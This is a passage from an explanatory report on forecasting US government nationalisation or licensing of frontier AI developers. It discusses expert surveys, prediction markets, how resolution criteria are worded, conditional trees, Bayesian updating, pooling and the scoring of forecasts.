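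The first forecasts predicted the final ones very well. On the main question R² was 0.9, meaning that participants' differences at the start account for 90% of the variance in their final forecasts. This doesn't show that the average stayed the same, because R² would also be 1 if everyone had added ten points. In their comments, eight of the eleven said they had raised their main forecast because of the historical data, and those who named a category mentioned megaprojects most often. The organisers describe the changes as fairly small on average. Participants did not become more certain, as the average interval widened from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

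The 34% is therefore close to a survey of what eleven informed people already believed. The organisers warn readers against relying on their own intuition instead, since a question that divides experts is probably very hard. That difficulty is also a good reason not to be confident in any number, including 34%. There is little evidence of how well the method works over long periods. The organisers found two studies suggesting that Delphi forecasts can be accurate over decades, and one study of individual forecasters that covered only slow-moving trends.

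### What 2026 did to their reasons

The participants gave their reasons before the US government had ever restricted a released model. Events since then have affected those reasons in different ways:

| Reason | Participants who gave it | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For: competition with China could force a government project | 3 | Rivalry continued, but officials responded with controls on chips and access |
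| Against: Washington prefers to support private companies | 4 | The September accord fits this, the June directive much less |
| Against: AIR-10 may arrive before a slow government acts | 4 | Another year passed without a known federal project |
| Against: officials would rather acquire a finished system | 3 | The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos |
| Against: officials may not notice AIR-10 | 1 | Officials began testing models before release |
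| Against: a project would cost too much | 1 | The government bought company shares but funded no known frontier project |

The worry that officials aren't paying attention has weakened the most. They reacted within days to a reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and they now see some models before customers do. But they responded by limiting who could use a model, not by building one. The government's reported use of Mythos also suggests that it can get much of what it wants from companies without running its own project.

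Nationalisation has become a little more mainstream as a political idea. Senator Bernie Sanders suggested in a newspaper article that Americans consider nationalising some powerful AI companies, according to an article on Webull. However, the July attack on Hugging Face, the closest event so far to the sudden disaster one participant had in mind, led to a voluntary accord. In June the government legally forced Anthropic to withhold a model, but the workshop's category covers forcing a company to build one.

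Together, these events are a reason to raise forecasts of licensing. They are a much weaker reason to change the 34%, because a government that can restrict private models has less need to build its own.

### A price of 40 cents

Kalshi is an American exchange where people bet real money on future events. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance (HR NEWS, *Betting on the Ballot*, 2026). One Kalshi contract pays out if the US government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. Its price implied a 37% chance on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company*, 2026). Octagon AI, which publishes analysis of such markets, later put it at 40%.

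The contract had hardly traded. Octagon AI counts 419 contracts traded in total, so all bets on it total at most $419. In April the price fell nine points and rose nine points two days later, with no known news to explain either move. Octagon AI's own model also estimates exactly 40%, but its explanation refers to what "a future Trump administration" might do, although Trump was already president, so its agreement with the market adds no evidence.

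Long contracts also tie up traders' money for years, a problem that more trading wouldn't solve. At the prices Octagon AI lists, a "yes" contract costs 40 cents and a "no" contract 62 cents. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest on the stake. Over the 3.7 years from April 2026 to the end of 2029, the trader's money would grow by about 16% elsewhere. Buying "yes" is then worthwhile only if the trader thinks the chance is above 46%, and buying "no" only if the trader thinks it is below 28%. Anyone whose estimate is between those numbers has no reason to trade, so the price can stay at 40 cents even if most informed people think the chance is 30%.

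Kalshi's record elsewhere is disputed. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, compared Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primary elections with the results. HR NEWS reports that in competitive races, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied. This is a single analysis by an advocacy group, and it tested odds only a day before each election, so it isn't much of a guide to the accuracy of a contract that runs for years.

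Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of buying contracts. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers a similar event before 2029, a deadline one year earlier than Kalshi's. The group's forecast was 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23% in June 2026, with 111. If the yearly risk is constant, 23% over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 corresponds to about 31% over three and a half. Kalshi's later deadline therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between 23% and its 40%. Different wording, thin trading or the cost of tying up money could explain the rest.

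### Why these numbers can't be averaged

The workshop report contrasts its 34% with a Metaculus forecast of 13% that a government project will develop the first transformative AI. The 13% apparently comes from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), where the government option was at 15% in July 2025. The question's six options add up to 106%, so government's share would be about 14% if they were scaled to 100%. The question stays open until 2100 and isn't limited to the United States.

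Suppose a forecaster wants one number for "government AI" and averages the workshop's 34%, Metaculus' 13% and Kalshi's 40%. The result is 29%, but no event has that probability. Three invented histories show how the answers can differ:

| Invented history | Workshop | Metaculus, 13% | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington takes over a small AI company in 2028. Private companies build AIR-10 in 2031 and transformative AI later | No | No | Yes |
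| A contractor builds AIR-10 for a US government-led project in 2033, and the project goes on to build transformative AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Chinese state project builds transformative AI in 2030. Nobody in the US builds AIR-10 by 2035 | Doesn't apply | Yes | No |

All three forecasts could be sensible at once. The 34% applies only if AIR-10 arrives in the US by 2035, the 13% includes every government in the world, and a takeover of any private AI company, however small, could count towards the 40%. To compare them, a forecaster has to choose one event, then work out what each source implies about it, leaving out any source that implies nothing.

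The forecast on a related question has hardly changed since the first American restrictions. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a 10% chance that a government project would develop the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In July 2026, after the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the forecast was 11%. Forecasters apparently didn't treat control over releases as a step towards government development, which would be consistent with the workshop's reasons.

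The forecasting-platform question closest to licensing is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), about a veto on the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. The forecast was 10% in June 2025, with 18 forecasters, and was still 10% that October. Anyone updating the forecast now has to decide whether the Commerce Department's power to impose an export licence by private letter counts as a formal veto.

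### Scenario forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, usually without giving its probability. The workshop report cites two. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, the US government enters a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls key decisions about training and deployment.

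These predictions can be checked only after someone has split them into separate claims with deadlines:

| Claim | Latest date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US government AGI project exists | End of 2028 | None known |
| The government has a close partnership with the leading developer | End of 2027 | Early testing and some intelligence work, with several companies |
| The government controls key deployment decisions | End of 2027 | Briefly, in June and July 2026 |
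| The government controls key training decisions | End of 2027 | No known case |

Neither scenario has failed yet, since both deadlines are still ahead. *AI 2027* got the direction right on deployment, but the partnership it describes requires three claims to be true at once. Assuming each has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, and it reaches its maximum of 50% only if they always occur together. Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, though readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim.

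Aschenbrenner's claim has the opposite weakness, because "some form of" project is so broad that almost anything might satisfy it. The Super Intelligence Force is a federal body whose name fits the claim, but it coordinates policy and doesn't train models. He or his readers would need to say before the end of 2028 whether such a body counts.

Scenarios also influence the markets. On Manifold, a prediction market where most people bet with play money, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* stood at 37% in November 2024. Its price chart shows a rise of 15 percentage points when the essay *Situational Awareness* was published. A forecaster who counts both the essay and the market price as evidence may be counting the same argument twice.

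### When the wording decides the answer

Traders who agree about what the government will do can still disagree about the price if they interpret the market's rules differently. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* was at 14% in April 2026. Under its rules, "functional control" includes the power to override the company's leadership on model deployment. Two months later, the Fable 5 directive overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use two of its models. A judge who read the rules literally could therefore resolve the market as "yes", even though hardly anybody would say that the government had seized Anthropic.

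Traders on Manifold's *Will the US government take control*, a similar market about Anthropic, debated in the comments whether it would count if the government forced the company into a federal project. One reread the rules and leaned towards "yes", and another then decided to vote yes on that basis. A price change at that point would have reflected the discussion of the rules rather than news about the government.

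Long rules can also produce odd results. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* defines "soft nationalisation" as federal control in at least two of three categories: management, operations and finance. In June 2025, it gave a 78% chance of soft nationalisation for at least one frontier developer by 2030, and 47% for "hard nationalisation", which requires majority ownership or comprehensive control. A strict licence for every training run wouldn't count as soft nationalisation, because it falls under operations alone. But a permanent government liaison with broad oversight, combined with a duty to share research with officials before publishing it, would count, even if the company could train and release whatever it liked. The 78% therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of licensing.

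A precise rule avoids such arguments but can miss the event people care about. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* resolves "yes" for 2026 only if a law or executive order places a new safety requirement on private developers because of their models' general abilities. It showed 21% in July 2026, with 820 forecasters, and Manifold has a question with the same title and criteria. The June order and the September accord were voluntary, and the Fable 5 directive was neither a law nor an executive order. Unless a qualifying law or order is enacted before the end of December, the question will resolve "no", even though 2026 was the year Washington first forced a frontier model off the market.

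The Manifold version also shows that some people now trade using language models. In May, an automated trader switched from "no" to "yes" after a report that the White House was studying compulsory vetting of new models. A language model with web access had given it a 45% estimate, while the market price was about 31%. The order the president signed in June was voluntary. If many traders rely on similar language models, they may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

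A question also needs to fit the legal form a policy might take. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" by 31 July 2026. The Fable 5 directive came before that deadline, but it restricted access to finished models rather than their development. The question's background notes explain that the Commerce Department had announced the end of the 2025 export rule but had not formally completed its withdrawal. Without that information, forecasters could disagree about whether reviving the rule would count as a new control.

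### Rewriting a vague question

Manifold's market *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves based on whether leading news networks or the government use the word "nationalisation". It also resolves "yes" if the US government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI laboratory. An arrangement that only resembles military contracting doesn't count.

The word "nationalisation" is a poor test because commentators already use it for small shareholdings, while a government that takes control might avoid it. The rules don't name the networks or explain how to tell which laboratory is leading. The prices also look carelessly set. They put the chance at 31% by 2028, still 31% by 2030, and 50% by 2031, which implies no risk for two years and then a sudden jump. A related Manifold market listed on the same page put the chance of a top laboratory being nationalised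 by 2030 at 42%.

A better version would use the definition of state control from the coding sheet:

**Will the US federal government control both training and release at a leading AI developer for at least 90 consecutive days, starting on or before 31 December 2029?**

- **Developer:** any of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord, or a successor that holds most of the company's model weights and research staff.
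- **Control:** federal officials can decide whether the company trains its most capable model and whether it releases that model, even if the company's management objects. The power may come from a law, an order, a contract or ownership.
- **Not enough:** a shareholding without these powers, a duty to report or test, an ordinary purchase, or a power only to block.
- **Evidence:** a published law, order, contract, court record or company filing. Without one, the question needs on-record confirmation from either the company or the government, plus independent reports from two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg.
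- **Doubtful cases:** three judges named before the question opens decide by majority on 30 April 2030. If the evidence is still insufficient, the answer is "no".

The resolution date allows time for an arrangement that begins on the last permitted day to reach its 90th day, 30 March 2030. Under the last rule, a secret takeover could resolve as "no", so the question measures only publicly documented control. The question's author should say so, because forecasters can't be scored on something nobody can verify.

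Before publishing a question, its author should test it on invented cases:

| Case | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| The state receives 5% of OpenAI without special powers, and networks call it nationalisation | Yes | No |
| Officials can block every release for a year, but can't order a training run | Depends on the news coverage | No |
| Officials direct a laboratory's training and releases for six months, and nobody says "nationalisation" | Probably no | Yes |
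| Officials do the same for 60 days | Depends on the news coverage | No |
| A defence contract lets officials decide when a company trains its best model and who gets it | Probably no | Yes |

The rewritten question clearly resolves "no" for a year in which officials can block every release, even though that would be a major change for developers. A separate question about licensing is needed to cover that case, such as whether developers will need approval before domestic release.

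### Splitting the question into a tree

A conditional tree breaks a large question into smaller ones whose answers should change the forecast. In a similar exercise, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, started from four possible states of the world in 2030. They asked experts which developments would lead to each one, ranked those developments, and then identified policies that the US government could adopt. Metaculus also has a series of nine questions called "Conditional Trees: AI Risk".

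The tree below leads to the rewritten question about state control. It splits first on whether a serious AI incident happens by the end of 2027, then on whether Congress passes a licensing law by the end of 2028. The numbers are invented. The chance of an incident is 20%. The chance of a law is 50% after an incident and 15% without one.

| Incident? | Licensing law? | Chance of this path | Chance of state control on this path | Contribution |
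|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 6% | 0.60% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 12% | 1.20% |
| No | Yes | 12% | 1% | 0.12% |
| No | No | 68% | 2% | 1.36% |

Adding the contributions gives a 3.3% chance of state control. An incident would raise it to 9%, and a period without one would lower it to just under 2%, so the incident question is worth watching.

In this example, the licensing law halves the chance of state control, whether or not there has been an incident, because officials who can refuse a release have less need to take over. But a forecaster who learns only that the law has passed would still put the chance of state control at 3.3%. The law is more likely to pass after an incident, and an incident also makes state control more likely, which cancels out the law's effect. Someone who asked only about the law would wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

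People often misread conditional forecasts as estimates of what a policy would cause. In a pair of forecasts on Metaculus, twelve forecasters estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software if the US did or didn't restrict computing power before 2026. The date was July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them. The delay caused by restrictions could differ from that 15-month gap, because a world in which the US imposes them might differ in other ways.

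The US didn't impose the restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast without scoring it. The invented tree would have the same problem with the forecasts of state control on three of its four paths, because only one path can happen. The path with both an incident and a licensing law has only a 10% chance of happening, so forecasters who care most about it may never find out whether their estimate was any good.

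## How to combine the evidence, score the forecast and update it

The forecast below estimates the probability that a binding US federal rule requiring government approval before the public release of some frontier models will be in force on 31 December 2028. It starts on 31 December 2026 and covers two years. A complete forecast needs a written rule for deciding the answer, a starting rate, an adjustment for recent evidence, and a plan for scoring and revision. All the probabilities are illustrative assumptions or are calculated from them.

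### The resolution criteria

The answer is "yes" only if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule is a statute, a regulation, an executive order or an order to a single company, and breaking it carries a legal penalty.
- It covers at least one general-purpose model that took 10²⁶ operations or more to train, or that the government has designated a "covered frontier model".
- The developer cannot lawfully offer the model to the general American public until an official agrees. A waiting period counts if officials can refuse during it, even if the developer may go ahead once it runs out.
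- The rule binds developers for at least 90 consecutive days that include 31 December 2028.
- A published text, a court record, a company filing or an on-record statement by the government or the developer shows all this. Three judges named in advance decide on 30 April 2029, and if they cannot tell, the answer is "no".

Bills already before Congress make good test cases. The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to misread because it contains a licence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce could license the independent organisations that assess AI companies. The models would need no licence. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power raises the bill from level 1 to level 2 on the coding sheet, but no higher.

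The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, comes closer. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for models above 10²⁶ operations, with daily fines for developers who release a model without complying. The rule would count if the department could keep a model off the market because of its test results, but not if a developer only had to hand the model over and wait for the tests to finish.

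| If this were in force on the date | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 executive order | No | Testing is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Officials can stop a release, but developers don't need approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Officials can order a shutdown after a catastrophic incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Depends on the final text | Compulsory tests, possibly without a power to refuse |
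| American AI Security Act | Yes | Release generally depends on following the reviewers' recommendations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | A ban offers no approval to apply for |
| A directive like the one on Fable 5 | No | It covers foreign nationals, so release to Americans stays lawful |

The last two answers may seem odd, since a ban is stricter than a licence and the Fable 5 directive did take a model away from Americans. A question author could reasonably choose the opposite answer in both cases before the question opens.

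### From a starting rate to a forecast

With the vague prior (0.5, 0) and ten country-years of exposure, the gamma-Poisson estimate of the chance of a move to licensing within two years is 9% if the June 2026 restrictions don't count as a transition and 24% if they do.

The next step is to add the evidence since July: the attack on Hugging Face, the Democrats' victory in November and the new bills. In its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models. It finds support in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. A single assumed likelihood ratio of 2 covers all this evidence, because the attack helped to produce the bills. The ratio excludes the June restrictions, which the starting values already include.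 It raises the 9% estimate to 16% and the 24% estimate to 39%.

Those are the chances of some move to licensing during the two years. They are too high for this question because the move might be informal or apply only to exports, and because a rule can begin and end before the date. For example, President Biden's reporting duty, whose order AGORA now lists as defunct, had taken effect by 31 January 2025 but was no longer in force that day, so a question about whether it was in force then would have resolved "no".

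Suppose that 60% of moves to licensing would meet the criteria when they began, and that 80% of those rules would still bind developers on the date:

| Step | June 2026 not counted | June 2026 counted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 9% | 24% |
| After a likelihood ratio of 2 | 16% | 39% |
| Move takes the required form (× 0.6) | 10% | 23% |
| Rule still in force on the date (× 0.8) | 8% | 19% |

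The forecaster should publish both columns, then weight them by the chance that developers still needed clearance on 9 September 2026, which would make the June restrictions a transition. If that chance is 25%, the weighted forecast is

$$0.25 \times 19\% + 0.75 \times 8\% \approx 10\%$$

The same weights give 22% for a move to licensing of any kind. If the government publishes its testing framework and the framework settles the matter, the 10% immediately becomes 8% or 19%, even though what officials are likely to do next hasn't changed. The 19% assumes that the clearance requirement has since lapsed. If the requirement still binds developers, the forecaster has to estimate how long it will last instead.

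The assumed likelihood ratio affects the forecast about as much as the disputed case does. Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 raises the weighted forecast from 6% to 17%.

A second estimate that follows the legal routes is a useful check. The current president's term runs until 20 January 2029, so any statute before the deadline needs his signature or enough votes to override his veto. Suppose Congress has a 20% chance of passing a suitable bill in time, and the bill then has a 15% chance of becoming law. That route contributes 3%, and if executive action adds another 4%, the total is about 7%. The difference between 7% and 10% is small compared with the range from 6% to 17%, so there is little point in reconciling the two estimates exactly.

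### Common errors and how they show up

The easiest error to make when following the news is counting the same event or source more than once. The president announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, and CBS News reported it in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* relayed a Wall Street Journal article about the force's 120-day deadline, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* drew on the same article. Hindustan Times also published *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

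A forecaster who starts at 10% and gives each of these four articles a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ends up at 36%. But the articles all cover the same task force, so one ratio is enough, and it gives 14%. Even 1.5 looks generous, because officials told the Journal that the force would leave the management of risks mainly to industry. A log with separate columns for the underlying event and the original source makes this double counting easier to spot.

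Forecasters may also be tempted to change the definition after the event, especially when a government intervenes case by case without clear rules, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes. A dated public copy of the criteria lets readers see whether a forecaster has changed them. If the criteria turn out to have a serious gap, the fair remedy is to void the question and open a new one, because editing the old wording lets the author decide which forecasts were right.

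Mixing conditional and unconditional probabilities usually leaves numbers that don't add up. In the calculation above, 60% is the chance that a move to licensing takes the required form, *given that one happens*. Quoting it as the chance of a rule would overstate the forecast sixfold. Forecasts for future news need the same care. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Super Intelligence Force recommends compulsory approval, and that the forecast would then rise to 25%. If today's forecast is 10%, the forecast without such a recommendation, $x$, has to satisfy

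$$0.10 \times 25\% + 0.90 \times x = 10\%$$

so $x$ is about 8%. A forecaster who plans to go up to 25% on a recommendation but stay at 10% otherwise has contradicted themselves, and should already be above 10%.

The fourth error is to treat an announcement as a rule in force. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated drug-style licensing for AI models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the order that followed was much lighter. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. The shelved draft and the order the president signed days later both excluded compulsory licensing, so anyone who had recorded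 a transition to licensing after Hassett's remarks would have been wrong.

To catch this error, the log needs separate dates for the proposal, the signature and the first day on which a developer could break the rule. Many forecasts of AI licensing would look less dramatic in such a log because they would have no third date.

### Pooling several forecasts

Pooling combines several people's forecasts of the same event into one. Suppose three forecasters who have read the criteria give 5%, 10% and 40%. Their average is 18% and their median is 10%. A third method converts each probability into odds, multiplies them together, takes the cube root and converts the result back:

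$$\left(\tfrac{0.05}{0.95} \times \tfrac{0.10}{0.90} \times \tfrac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.157 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 14\%$$

For an unlikely event, the average depends mostly on the highest forecast. The median ignores how far away the highest forecast is. The odds method gives a result between the two here, but a single answer of 0% makes the whole group's forecast 0%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* compared its plain average with three more complex statistical methods, which gave similar results. A forecaster should choose a method before seeing the answers, because the choice here moves the result from 10% to 18%.

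Some forecasters also push a pooled estimate further from 50%, assuming that each person knew something the others didn't. If three people independently find different reasons to think a law unlikely, the group should be more confident than any of them. For example, raising the odds of 0.157 to the power 1.5 lowers the estimate from 14% to 6%. For this question, the three forecasters have probably read the same coverage of the same few events, so the adjustment would count the same evidence twice.

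When one forecaster gives 5% and another gives 40%, the first step is to find out why they differ. The forecaster at 40% may have coded June 2026 as a transition without allowing for the form of the rule or whether it would survive. If so, that forecaster has answered a different question, and whoever pools the forecasts should leave the 40% out until it has been revised.

### Scoring

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

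| Forecast | Brier, answer "no" | Brier, answer "yes" | Logarithmic, "no" | Logarithmic, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 39% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

With either score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 10% and reports it expects a Brier score of $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or 0.09. Reporting 0% to look decisive or 20% to look cautious worsens the expected score to 0.10.

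The two scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. If the rule is in force on the date, someone who said 0.1% gets almost the same Brier score as someone who said 1%, but a logarithmic score of 6.9 instead of 4.6. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better for readers who would suffer if a forecaster dismissed a real risk, such as a developer with no plan for licensing. The Brier score is easier to average over many questions, because one very wrong forecast can't dominate the average.

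One resolved question is very weak evidence of skill. Suppose Ann forecasts a 10% chance of "yes", Ben forecasts 39%, and the answer is "no". Ann gets the better score, but she gave "no" a 90% chance and Ben gave it 61%, so the likelihood ratio in her favour is only 0.90/0.61, or about 1.5. An observer who initially thought Ann and Ben were equally likely to have the right probability should now give Ann a 60% chance of having it.

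If Ann and Ben each repeated their forecasts on a series of independent questions where the true chance was 10%, it would take about 14 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Ann's favour. Telling a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 16% would take about 200. There won't be 200 independent questions about AI regimes for a long time, so nobody will be able to show from results that the likelihood ratio in this forecast should have been 2 rather than 1.

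### Questions that resolve sooner

A set of smaller questions gives forecasters something to score before 2029, and some of the answers should also move the main forecast.

| Question | Deadline | Effect of a "yes" on the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will all six companies in the accord have confirmed that they hired an outside auditor? | 31 January 2027 | Almost none |
| Will the Super Intelligence Force have submitted its report? | 31 March 2027 | None by itself |
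| Will the force publicly recommend compulsory approval before release? | 30 April 2027 | Large rise |
| Will a congressional committee hold a hearing on a bill that meets the criteria? | 30 June 2027 | Small rise |
| Will the government publish its testing framework? | 30 June 2027 | Depends on the text |
| Will the Commerce Department require a licence for another named American model? | 31 December 2027 | Moderate rise |
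| Will either house of Congress pass a bill that meets the criteria? | 31 December 2027 | Large rise |

The deadline for a forecasting question should allow for delay. In September 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, hoped for a hearing in November and thought his whole AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. A question with a deadline of 31 December 2026 would mostly have tested whether forecasters believed Obernolte's timetable.

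These questions are also related to each other. A bill seldom reaches a floor vote without attention in committee, and a serious incident would make "yes" more likely for most of the questions. Seven correct forecasts would therefore be weaker evidence of skill than seven correct forecasts on independent questions. Adding questions about other jurisdictions and about AI policies unrelated to licensing would test skill better.

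### When to update

Fixing the review dates and responses in advance helps keep the forecast from jumping after dramatic headlines and staying put when nothing happens.

| Date | What to check | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies have an internal team, an auditor and an announced process for controls | No change |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins | Note which bills return, and whether any now requires approval |
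| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal controls are due | No change, unless officials punish a late company |
| February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force report | 25% if it recommends compulsory approval, about 8% if it doesn't |
| First day of each month | China's final export list, which has no announced date | No change unless Washington responds with a domestic rule |
| 31 December 2027 | Halfway review | Recalculate with the year's record |
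| 2 October 2028 | Last day to sign a law that takes effect after 90 days | Cut the chance of a new statute sharply |

The report is the most informative item, but the most likely outcome will probably give forecasters little information. According to Hindustan Times, the force's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would count as level 1. The force must also consider the consequences of excessive regulation. Its work can run past 120 days, so if no report has appeared by late February, that is only weak evidence, and the forecaster should wait before moving to 8%.

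China's final list belongs in the schedule because it would change Chinese export rules, and the main forecast for China should account for it. Its likelihood ratio for American domestic approval is close to 1, so it should barely change that forecast. Forecasters who follow both countries can easily let a big event in one influence a forecast about the other.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a move to licensing. If none has happened by the end of 2027, the same calculation with eleven country-years of exposure and one year left gives about 6%. A forecaster who keeps the forecast at 10% is implicitly assuming that the rate has risen, which may be right but needs a reason.

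Late in the period, how long a rule takes to come into force matters more than political support. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to build the testing framework, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start its programme. A law with a one-year delay would have to pass by the end of 2027 to take effect in time. The lawmakers and president elected in November 2028 will take office in January 2029, too late to make new rules within the period.

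An unscheduled event, such as another attack by AI agents, justifies an immediate review. Two people could each write down a likelihood ratio for the event before discussing it. They could then review their figures a week later, because the first reports have often changed by then.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI policy can affect the outcome, because officials and companies can read it and act on it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" both when people claim that an American project is imminent and when they claim that one is implausible. If experts insist that the government will never require approval, for example, developers may not hire the testing staff or keep the records that a workable approval system needs, and officials may then improvise a system after a crisis.

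A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely. A developer who reads that licensing is likely may lobby against it, or accept outside audits so that a law seems unnecessary. The cancelled signing in May 2026 resembles this, since the expectation that the president was about to sign gave opponents a reason to act that night. But they delayed the order by only days, and it contained no licensing provisions.

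The effect can be put into the forecast itself. Suppose the chance of a rule is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of $p$ adds $0.3p$ because officials start to prepare. An accurate published forecast then has to satisfy

$$p = 0.10 + 0.3p$$

which gives about 14%. If publication lowers the chance by $0.3p$ instead, the accurate figure is just under 8%. In practice nobody knows the 0.3, and for most forecasts it is probably close to zero, because few officials will read them. It could be much larger for a number that a government agency publishes, or one that a well-known laboratory head repeats to Congress.

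Scoring rules can't show whether a forecast changed the probability of the event it predicted. If publishing a 14% forecast raises the probability from 10% to 14%, because officials prepare for a rule they would otherwise have ignored, the forecaster gets the same expected score as one who correctly predicted a 14% chance without influencing anybody.

Forecasters can limit the damage without keeping their work secret. They can publish the conditions along with the number, so that readers don't shorten "10%, or 25% if the task force recommends approval" to "experts expect licensing". They can also deposit a dated forecast privately before publication, with an estimate of the probability if nobody acts on the forecast. Comparing the private and public versions will show whether the forecaster adjusted the public number for its expected effect on readers, but not how much influence the forecast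 had.
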